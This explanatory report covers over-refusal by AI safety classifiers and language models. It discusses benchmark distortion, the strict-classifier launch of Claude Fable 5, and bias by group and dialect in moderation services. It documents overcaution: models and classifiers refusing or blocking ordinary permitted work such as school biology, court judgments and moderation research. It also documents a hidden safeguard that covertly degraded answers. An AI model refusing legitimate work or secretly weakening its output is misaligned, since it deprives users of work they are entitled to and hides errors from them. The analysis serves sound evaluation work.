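A test that sends prompts through a company's interface measures the model and its classifiers together. *RefusalBench* recorded any answer blocked by a provider's filter as a direct refusal on safety grounds, without consulting its judges. Every refusal recorded for a Claude model on the control set came from such a block.

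The scores for the main prompts also suggest a shared filter. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave different results in only six of 703 paired trials, which would be surprising if the models were deciding separately. Weidener and colleagues therefore say that the Claude figures describe Anthropic's whole service. Customers need that information, but the figures don't show what the models would do without the filter, or whether refusals jumped with Opus 4.7 because of new training or a stricter classifier.

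Blocks can distort tests that have nothing to do with refusal. *GlobeBench* (2026) measures how well models can simulate an environment in text. Claude Opus 5 refused 64% of its items and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41%, almost always with a notice about restricted cybersecurity content. On the items they answered, they scored 44.2% and 44.9%. If each refusal counts as a failure, the scores become about 16% and 26%. The newer model then looks far more capable, when most of the difference comes from fewer blocks. Leaving out the refusals isn't a complete solution either, because the items a model answered may be easier than those it refused. (*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found a similar distortion in medical tests.)

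Researchers can avoid the confusion by recording blocks separately, as Jordan did, or by running models on their own computers, as Kucherenko and colleagues did. Running models locally removes the provider's filters, but it only works if the weights can be downloaded.

### From test prompts to ordinary requests

Ordinary prompts produce very few refusals, which is why Cui and colleagues had to write special ones. To estimate an everyday rate from a test like theirs, an operator needs to know how many legitimate requests resemble the test prompts:

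overall rate = s · r_test + (1 − s) · r_other

Here s is the share of legitimate requests that resemble the test, r_test is the refusal rate on those requests and r_other is the rate on the rest. Suppose a system refuses 10% of the requests that resemble the test and none of the rest. If 1% of a service's legitimate requests resemble the test, the system wrongly refuses 0.1% of all legitimate requests. For a toxicologist, half of whose legitimate requests resemble the test, the rate is 5%.

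A model can refuse real documents more often than test prompts. Kucherenko and colleagues tested models on OR-Bench prompts and asked them to extract information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. In German, Gemma 4 refused 0.1% of the paragraphs and an average of 4.4% of the prompts. Llama 3.1 refused 25.6% of the paragraphs and 16.4% of the prompts. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but a court that chose Llama for its OR-Bench score would have underestimated how often it would refuse these paragraphs.

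### How many prompts are enough?

If a system wrongly flags a share p of harmless prompts, the chance that it flags none of n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Harmless prompts tested, none flagged | Highest plausible false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
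| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A system could score perfectly on XSTest's 250 safe prompts and still wrongly refuse 1.2% of harmless requests, or 12,000 per million. Even that figure assumes the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter, which they are not, because they were written by hand.

Confirming a rate below 0.05% takes 6,000 prompts if none are flagged, about 9,500 if one is, and about 12,600 if two are. A good classifier can easily fail such a test by bad luck. One with a true rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the limit, has a 45% chance of flagging at least one prompt in 6,000.

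Repeating the same prompts does little to make a measured refusal rate more precise. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the *RefusalBench* control prompts in 75 out of 75 trials, and the published 95% confidence interval runs from 95.1% to 100%. But the trials used only 15 different prompts. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the interval should start at about 80%.

OR-Bench has more than enough prompts to confirm an over-refusal rate of 0.05%, but its labels aren't accurate enough. If 1.8% of its 80,000 "harmless" prompts are really harmful, a perfect classifier would refuse about 1,440 of them and be given an over-refusal rate of 1.8%, which is 36 times as high.

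For a service that is already running, starting from the refusals is often easier. A flag rate on live traffic, such as Anthropic's reported 0.05%, includes correct refusals, but people can label a random sample of the refused requests to estimate how many were wrong. Suppose a service refuses 500 of a million requests, and reviewers find that 120 of a sample of 200 were legitimate. About 300 of the 500 refusals were then mistakes, which gives a false-positive rate of about 0.03%, with a margin of error of roughly 0.003 percentage points. This method takes 200 labels instead of 6,000 and uses real requests, but it requires permission to read them and reviewers who can agree on which were legitimate.

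## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was launched with deliberately strict classifiers?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers deliberately set strictly enough to flag many harmless requests. It was the first "Mythos"-class model available to the public. Anthropic had previously offered such models only to selected organisations because they were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over the following months the company apologised for one of the new safeguards, tightened another and loosened two.

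### A wide safety margin

At launch, three sets of classifiers diverted flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notified the user. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival). Anthropic considered this a far better experience than a refusal, and reported that fewer than 5% of sessions had any requests diverted.

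Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic no longer trusted that approach, partly because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and partly because the models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, Mythos-class models with no task-specific training beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 for the time being.

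Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains safety margins with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. The classifier blocks harmful and ambiguous requests, as well as a neighboring band of probably harmless ones, which is the safety margin. With a wider margin, fewer dangerous requests get through, and someone who gets slightly past the classifier will probably reach only harmless material. The margin at Fable 5's launch was much wider than at any earlier launch.

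A low threshold can create such a margin, and so can a broad policy. In biology, the breadth of the policy probably mattered more. A question about why giraffes have long necks has almost no chance of contributing to a weapon, so even a very strict threshold on the probability of harm should let it through. But a classifier that looks for biology in general will flag it confidently and correctly, because the question is about biology. A more accurate version of that classifier would still flag it, so the policy itself has to change.

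The 5% figure is an average over all traffic, so the rate could vary widely by subject. If 4% of sessions were about biology and all of them fell back, while only 1% of other sessions did, the average would be just under 5%.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Another safeguard covered work on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure that trains large models. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but the system deliberately made the answers less useful without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which describes its safety testing, and estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

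Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes a backlash that began within hours and included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and argued that it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and promised to make the safeguard visible.

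*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release it quickly and expected very few false positives.

That reasoning is coherent, but it is based on the number of false alarms and leaves out how much harm each one does. An engineer who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the request or use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend days looking for a mistake in her own work, or build on bad advice. She also can't report the error, so Anthropic loses the complaints that would help it correct the classifier. Outsiders couldn't check the claim of very few false positives either, because they couldn't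 see when a request had been flagged.

After the change, flagged requests fell back openly to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API received a reason for the refusal. An Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the visibility but thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction. Anthropic kept the restriction, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still listed distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design among the topics that could trigger a fallback.

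### Suspension, and a stricter classifier for code

The US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a weakness in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

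Anthropic concluded that the weakness gave access only to routine defensive work that several less capable models could also do. By its own account, then, the safety margin had worked. Anthropic still worked with the government to train a stricter classifier, which blocked the reported behaviour in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

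Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. If the company's assessment of the weakness was right, programmers got more false alarms and very little extra protection. But they also regained access to the model, which the government might not have allowed without the change.

### What outsiders measured

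Users soon collected examples of harmless requests that Fable had passed to Opus. The developer Osmani listed "What is a cell?", a request for help with nicotine withdrawal, a statistics calculator for clinical trials and a question about the model's favourite lobe-finned fish. He thought the safeguards had a reasonable purpose but produced too wide a range of false positives. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

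*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, gathers several independent measurements of how often Fable fell back to another model. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Most of those tasks were science questions. Artificial Analysis counted Opus's answers toward Fable's score, so the score reflects both models. The 8% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 5%, which is a share of users' sessions rather than test tasks.

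Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable twice on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable got 93.18% when Opus answered the questions that Fable's classifiers had blocked, but 55.56% when each block counted as a wrong answer, which moved it from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point gap consists of blocked questions that Opus answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least that share of the test. If Opus got about 93% of the blocked questions right, they blocked about 40% of the test.

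The higher score is closer to what a student would experience in Anthropic's app, and the lower one is closer to what a developer gets without setting up a fallback. For most other work, the fallback makes little difference. Fable scored 75.14% on the overall Vals Index with it and 74.92% without it.

Switching models partway through a long task may do more damage than switching between separate questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that an AI agent carries out on its own, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus took over some or all of the work, though those tasks may have been harder to begin with. The testers reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, but the combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% involved Opus, if that rate is a plain average over all tasks.

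An undated, self-published test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. It took the first 15 in each of eight subjects:

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
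| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Fable's classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered them all. The blocked questions included ones on natural selection in giraffes and how long muscles take to recover after intense exercise. The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on the mix of subjects the tester chose. Eleven of the blocks were in virology, which the tester expected the classifier to flag. Excluding virology and computer security, which the tester also included as a comparison, the classifiers blocked 32 of 90 questions.

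The samples are also small. The test highlights that high-school biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions, but a gap at least that large between two groups of 15 would arise by chance about one time in ten. None of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics was blocked, but that is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 6%. The evidence that the classifier blocked most high-school biology questions is much stronger. If it had blocked 80% of such questions, the chance of it blocking all 15 in the sample would have been less than 4%. This supports Anthropic's statement that it had blocked almost all biology.

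These figures describe the classifiers at one moment, and Anthropic can change the classifiers without changing the model. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic now kept all prompts sent to Mythos-class models for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions. Anthropic wanted the records partly to identify false positives.

### The August revision

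By August, Fable's refusal to discuss biology had become a running joke, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Some users also reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task. On 6 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier in its own products, and the cloud platforms that resell its models were to follow.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company made the new version of its classifier. It first rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments on the changes. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and tested it.

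In those tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across Anthropic's products. The company expected users to notice this mainly when asking about symptoms, laboratory results or biology coursework, and it promised health professionals more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, now to the newer Opus 5. The pharmacist's leaflet on overdoses is hard to place because it is both clinical advice and toxicology.

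Anthropic gave no miss rate for the new classifier, saying only that it "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. The 85% cut in fallbacks could therefore describe quite different classifiers. Suppose the old version diverted 1,000 biology requests, of which 100 were dual-use research that Anthropic still wanted to divert. An 85% cut leaves 150 fallbacks. If these include all 100 research requests, false alarms have fallen from 900 to 50 with no new misses. If they include only 50 of the research requests, false alarms have fallen to 100 and half the research now gets through.

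Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving toward the dual-use requests, and the company says the classifier has also become better at telling these requests from harmless ones. Moving the boundary alone would usually let more dual-use requests through, but a better classifier would not necessarily do so. Anthropic did not say how much each change contributed.

The 85% figure also changed meaning. In August it was the drop in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* used it for the drop in how often the safeguards fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The first is a change in a flag rate and the second is a change in the false-positive rate for one type of request, so both could be about 85%, but neither follows from the other.

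Fable 5.1, which Anthropic introduced in that announcement, also had looser cybersecurity safeguards. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Elsewhere in the announcement, Anthropic called this a 60% drop in false positives. But part of the drop came from a policy change that let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Some requests that the classifier had correctly flagged in July were now allowed. Such a change can be sensible, but it lowers the flag rate even if the classifier is no better at applying the rules.

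### Access for verified biologists

Verifying users helps when a vaccine developer and someone planning an attack ask the same question, because it adds information about who is asking. Suppose that one in 100,000 biology requests from the public is malicious, compared with one in 10 million from vetted laboratories, and that a particular request is 1,000 times as common among malicious users as among legitimate ones. The chance that this request is malicious is then about 1% if it comes from the public and 0.01% if it comes from a vetted laboratory. An operator who considers a miss 999 times as bad as a false alarm should block requests with more than a 0.1% chance of being malicious, and would therefore block this request from the public but allow it from the laboratory.

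Anthropic had promised at launch that some biomedical researchers could join an access programme "in the coming weeks". On 27 August, it announced that it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government. Other researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use Opus models. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives members a Mythos model with safeguards suited to professional research, but the other restrictions remain. In September, access to Mythos 5.1 was still limited to a set of American organisations.

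Security teams have a similar scheme. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers of access, so teams could apply for the level that suited their work. In it, the company acknowledged that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, kept strong biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research could by then apply for Mythos 5.2 through an expanded version of the programme. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same price, so applicants gain only the looser safeguards.

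How much those safeguards hinder an unverified researcher depends on the task. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a general test of scientific work, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For protein design, it reports only Mythos's score, 85.1%. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on the same protein design test with its safeguards off, so a fallback to an Opus model need not mean using a much less capable one. But the public version of Opus has safeguards too, and Weidener and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 refused most harmless requests about protein design, so a researcher sent to Opus for such work may be refused again.

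As of September, Anthropic also charged for requests that its biology classifier blocked before Fable had written anything, but not for those that its cybersecurity classifier blocked at the same stage. Anthropic said that the charge was meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. A toxicologist whose legitimate request was blocked this way by mistake would still be charged for it.

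### Was the strict launch justified?

Anthropic defends the strict launch by comparing it with holding Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. A delay would have kept the model from programmers, analysts and others whose work rarely touched biology. Biologists would have gained nothing, since they would have kept using Opus, which is where the fallbacks sent them anyway. The company's tests also indicated that Fable could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. If a miss could contribute to an irreversible attack, while a false alarm gives the user a slightly weaker answer to a question about cells, the cost rule supports a very low threshold.

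Critics argue that this understates what people lost. Anthropic sees biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity to do good, yet it closed off those fields. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led its effort to build an AI scientist, pointed to work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease and argued that concentrating such capabilities slows science. If a treatment arrives later, patients suffer harm that the fallback rate doesn't measure. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier AI research while limiting others who tried, which increases its power over them. Safeguards can have that effect even if the company's motives are good. The public also has to take the safeguards' benefits largely on trust, because Anthropic has not published a miss rate for the biology classifier before or after August.

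Anthropic's argument is convincing for virology and molecular design, where it could not yet separate dangerous work from useful work and a mistake might be catastrophic. It is much weaker for school biology. Blocking questions about natural selection protected nobody, and a few weeks of work on the rules removed most such blocks. Those blocks were a result of releasing the model early. They were a fairly minor problem for people who got a good answer from Opus, but not for developers whose software stopped. Researchers have a better complaint, because Opus was the poorest substitute for their work and the first of them got access to the stronger model about eleven weeks after the launch.

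## Which legitimate writing is wrongly flagged, and what does it cost publishers?

Fable 5's classifiers mostly hindered biologists and security teams. Classifiers for hate, violence and sexual content affect far more writers, because ordinary journalism, fiction and health advice routinely deal with those subjects. They wrongly flag a disproportionate share of texts that name a minority group, quote abuse to criticise it, or are written in some dialects of English.

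### Five commercial services, tested on the same texts

Many publishers use a ready-made classifier instead of training their own. The New York Times and Vox Media, for example, have used Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited Perspective and four paid or free competitors in 2024 with more than five million queries. The test texts were in English and came from four datasets, and about half of the texts were hateful. Each cell below gives the false-positive rate, then the miss rate.

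| Service | Civil Comments (long comments) | HateXplain (short posts) | Social Bias Inference Corpus (implicit hate) | ToxiGen (machine-written, implicit hate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
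| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |

(OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen may be a mistake. Its published accuracy of 70.3% on that dataset implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts.)

The harmless texts in these datasets are far more contentious than a typical draft, so a publisher should expect lower false-positive rates. The rates also vary between datasets. Amazon's service, for example, wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless texts in one dataset and 44% in another. Jigsaw advertises an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective, meaning that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 97% of the time. Hartmann and colleagues also measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets.

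To find out what the services were reacting to, the auditors replaced words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority group and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. The words "gay", "Jewish" and "Muslim" tended to raise the score, with "gay" adding an average of 0.24. An increase of that size would move a harmless sentence from 0.35 to 0.59, above a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's service reacted least to these substitutions, and words for Latino and Asian people made little difference on most services.

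Google's service produced the most extreme result. Given 200 hateful and 200 harmless ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, it flagged 385, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. Hateful texts that named no group, or referred to one in coded language, often passed. The same reliance on words therefore causes both false alarms and missed hateful texts, as the AutoMod audit also suggested.

The auditors then read a sample of 928 false alarms from all five services. Many were plain descriptive statements (9% to 35%, depending on the service) or neutral sentences that named a group (6% to 27%). Replies that argued against hate speech made up 6% to 9%. But the auditors judged that 2% to 13% of the sampled texts were in fact hateful, so labeling mistakes in the datasets account for part of the measured error rates. The results are from 2024, and the companies may have improved the services since.

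### The same sentence, seven different scores

A publisher that changes supplier can change which drafts it blocks without changing its policy. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested more than 1.3 million artificial sentences on seven systems, including moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and four general-purpose language models. The hateful sentences combined each of 125 groups with the same set of insults and calls for harm, so that only the group changed.

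Mistral's moderation service gave insults aimed at "woke people" an average score of 0.94, while OpenAI's gave the same insults 0.42. For insults aimed at Christians, the systems' averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.97. The systems agreed most about insults based on sexual orientation, race and gender, and least about those based on education, class or personal interests.

The language models also turned scores into verdicts differently for different groups. Fasching and Lelkes asked each of them for a score and a yes-or-no verdict, then fitted a curve for each group:

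P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b · s)))

Here s is the model's score, and a and b are numbers fitted to that group's sentences. The verdict changes from no to yes at s = −a/b. If b is 20 for two groups, but a is −8 for one and −12 for the other, the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6. A sentence that scores 0.5 then has an 88% chance of a "yes" in the first group and a 12% chance in the second.

Mistral Large had a tipping point of about 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asians and more than 0.6 for a slur against Black people. The last figure is less reliable because the model often refused to score sentences that contained slurs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had tipping points close to zero for the worst slurs, so they called nearly every such sentence hateful whatever score they gave it. The two moderation services seemed to use a fixed threshold for all groups, about 0.63 for Mistral's and 0.40 for OpenAI's.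 A fixed threshold is not necessarily fairer, because the scores also depended on the group.

All of these tipping points come from hateful sentences, so a low tipping point does not show that a system raises false alarms. To test for false alarms, Fasching and Lelkes wrote positive sentences about the same groups. Most systems gave the positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Perspective and Mistral's moderation service gave them about 0.1. Mistral's service scored praise for white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.02. Mistral's score may be the better one, since many publishers would want to flag that praise.

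The disagreement between systems is a bigger problem for a novelist or historian who uses a slur in a sentence that isn't hostile. When the researchers put severe racial slurs into the pattern "All [slur] are great people", Claude gave scores of 0.86 to nearly 1, and OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.02 to 0.14. Whether such a sentence breaks a policy depends on what the policy says about slurs, and the researchers gave these systems no policy in their prompts. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are less useful now than the method, which a publisher could repeat on any current system.

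### Dialects and languages

Some classifiers penalise how people write as well as what they write about. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, and found that text in African American English scored on average 1.8 times as high for toxicity as text in standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for identity-based hatred. These ratios compare scores, not false alarms, which also depend on the threshold. If the average score rises from 0.05 to 0.09, a threshold of 0.5 might flag almost no additional text, while a threshold of 0.07 could flag a great deal more. Ghimire similarly blames the harm more on the thresholds people set than on the biased scores alone.

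*Not Safe for All* (2026) measures wrong blocks directly, though on requests to image generators. One text filter blocked harmless requests in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than similar requests in standard English. Indian English showed almost no gap. Adding a comparable number of typos to standard English did not have the same effect, so the filter was reacting to the dialect and not just to unfamiliar spelling.

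For languages other than English, the most detailed recent comparison is by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They tested five open systems in 11 languages on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as "negated" insults and replies that quote hate to condemn it. They also tested hateful sentences that contained no slurs or swearing. These are some of their results, with the share of harmless sentences flagged followed by the share of hateful ones missed:

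| Language | Word list | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% / 61% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| Spanish | 37% / 63% | 31% / 9% | 64% / 4% |
| Polish | 14% / 85% | 31% / 19% | 64% / 3% |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0% / 100% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

All three systems had their lowest false positive rates on Hindi because they handle Hindi very poorly. The word list contains Hindi words in Devanagari script, so it matched nothing in the test sentences, which were written in Latin letters. The two guard models flagged fewer Hindi sentences of every kind, harmful as well as harmless.

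The two guard models' false-positive rates differed between languages by no more than chance would produce. Most of the inequality between languages was in how much hate the models missed. Chance differences can be larger than readers expect. If ten languages all had a true false-positive rate of 10% and were tested on 100 texts each, the best and worst would differ by about nine percentage points on average. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that a test needs about 200 texts per language to detect a language that fares ten points worse than the rest, and about 800 to detect a five-point gap.

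These rates are high because the sentences are difficult and the developers built the guard models to judge chatbot requests, not social media posts. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds safety systems, and their paper argues for a different approach to detecting harm. But their data and the guard models are public, so others can check the results.

Uneven training data can produce cruder mistakes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an early version of a guard model whose developers had translated only the harmful examples into other languages. The model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and gave the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" a harm score close to 1.

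People who use chatbots in smaller languages may also get fewer direct answers. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put 1,118 sensitive questions and statements to 15 models. The models refused, evaded or otherwise moderated 34% of the prompts in Zulu, 28% in German and 22% in Portuguese. Some of the prompts were hateful or dangerous, so these are not false-positive rates. The researchers suspect the models saw little Zulu in training and err on the side of caution, but they did not test this.

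### Fiction, history and news

Wikipedia is useful for testing a classifier on legitimate text, because it covers violent and sensitive subjects in a neutral tone. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, collected 3,121 Wikipedia texts on 421 social issues and ran them repeatedly through OpenAI's moderation service. The service flagged 2.4% of the texts, and violence was the reason for 81.5% of the flags.

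The flagged texts included film plots, descriptions of television police dramas and an account of human rights abuses in Turkmenistan. A biographical passage about Joe Biden's family triggered a flag because it described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter. OpenAI's published policy allowed neutral descriptions of violence in context, so most of these look like false alarms under that policy. Topics that are politically sensitive in China, such as the one-child policy, had a higher flag rate of 5.2%. For a publisher of history or current affairs, 2% to 5% is probably a more realistic starting assumption than the rates of well under 0.1% that AI companies report for all their traffic.

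Content filters have wrongly flagged fiction since at least AI Dungeon's filter. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT wrote 3,309 synopses of 100popular American television shows. OpenAI's moderation flagged a substantial share of them, and flagged some genres more than others. A summary of a murder mystery has to mention the murder, so if a filter flags it for that, the writer can't fix the problem by revising.

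A book's reputation may also affect how a model describes it. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) compares models' answers about restricted books with those about other books. The answers mentioned sexual content for 87.5% of the restricted books, although only an estimated 60% to 70% contain any. They treated the violence in classics such as *War and Peace* much more leniently, describing it as historically instructive. The study did not test whether models would block an unpublished manuscript. But a new novelist has no such reputation to provide context, and a publisher that uses a model to screen manuscripts for sexual content should check the model's answers against the text.

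News that quotes abuse, like the councillor story, is also at risk. In Sabadin and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen3Guard model flagged about 65% of replies that quoted or mentioned hate in order to oppose it. It also flagged 52% of sentences in which members of a group used a slur for themselves. Historical quotations can cause the same trouble. Boicel (2024), in *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*, pasted part of a Malcolm X speech into ChatGPT in September 2023 and got a content warning with no information about the speech or its author. (She describes her tests as unscientific, and OpenAI has replaced the model since.)

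Models may also refuse to help an editor make a quotation less offensive. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines cases where models declined to rewrite hateful text in inoffensive language. In Spanish, more than 30% of one model's wrong refusals involved texts with swear words, but in French the figure was at most about 8% for any model. The French refusals seem to have happened because the models misunderstood the request, so removing the swear words first would probably have helped little.

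The models that news publishers use can also change without notice. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat the Wikipedia texts. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for texts on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025, while GPT-5's did not rise. These were the models' own refusals, and some of GPT-4.1's cited the length of the text, so the cause is uncertain. A newsroom that tested GPT-4.1 on these texts in mid-August would still have greatly underestimated its refusal rate two weeks later.

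### Health, law and security

Models' treatment of health topics can also change suddenly. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for Wikipedia texts on abortion jumped from 0% to 20% in Dai and colleagues' tests. Texas legislators had just passed a bill allowing people to sue anyone who sends abortion medication by post, but the timing only suggests a possible connection. Whatever the cause, a clinic preparing a factual leaflet on abortion could have had its text refused too.

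The choice of model can matter even more on sexual subjects. Lipphardt and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54% of their German prompts about sexuality, compared with 7% for GPT-4.1. The researchers chose prompts likely to cause controversy, so the results are better evidence that models disagree than that they refuse wrongly. Neither study tested a publisher's classifier on sex-education drafts, which would be the most useful test for a school publisher.

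Legal work provides better evidence about real documents, but it concerns refusals by the models themselves. Kucherenko and colleagues ran their test on Swiss criminal judgments both with and without a statement that the user was legal counsel for a national supreme court. The table shows the share of paragraphs refused:

| Model | English, no role given | English, court role | French, no role given | French, court role |
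|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 69.0% | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Explaining a legitimate purpose made Llama refuse more than two thirds of the English paragraphs. A legal publisher using it to summarise judgments would have to summarise most of the text by hand. Gemma and Qwen hardly refused anything, so the subject matter alone doesn't explain the refusals. The researchers could not say why explaining the purpose had this effect.

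In cybersecurity, *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that models refused more often when users said they were authorised to do the work. Research on moderation can be blocked too. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to use Gemini to help judge how heavily chatbots had moderated their answers, but it blocked every attempt on safety grounds, so they had to use other models.

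### Review hours and delays

When a person checks every flagged draft, each false alarm adds to the reviewer's work. Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 legitimate drafts a month and each review takes 15 minutes. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 2% would wrongly flag 200 drafts, which would take 50 hours to review. Lowering the rate to 0.2% would reduce that to 20 drafts and 5 hours.

The total workload falls less sharply, because reviewers also have to read the drafts that the classifier flags correctly. If it catches 95 violations a month, reviewing them takes nearly 24 hours whatever the false-positive rate. Reducing that rate from 2% to 0.2% then cuts the total from about 74 hours to 29, or about 60%.

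At $40 an hour, the 50 hours cost $2,000, or 20 cents per legitimate draft. For most publishers, the delays probably cost more. If a reviewer takes a day to reach each flagged draft, 200 legitimate pieces come out a day late every month. A one-day delay hardly matters for a textbook chapter, but it can make a news report worthless. Publishers that automatically block flagged drafts save the review time but may lose legitimate work.

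The delays also fall more heavily on some reporters than others, which the average doesn't show. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 drafts are court reports, and the classifier wrongly flags 20% of them but only about 1% of everything else. Each group then produces about 100 false alarms, so court reports account for about half the total despite being 5% of the drafts. A court reporter who files 20 pieces a month would have about four held up each month, while a colleague on another desk with the same output would have one held up about every five months.

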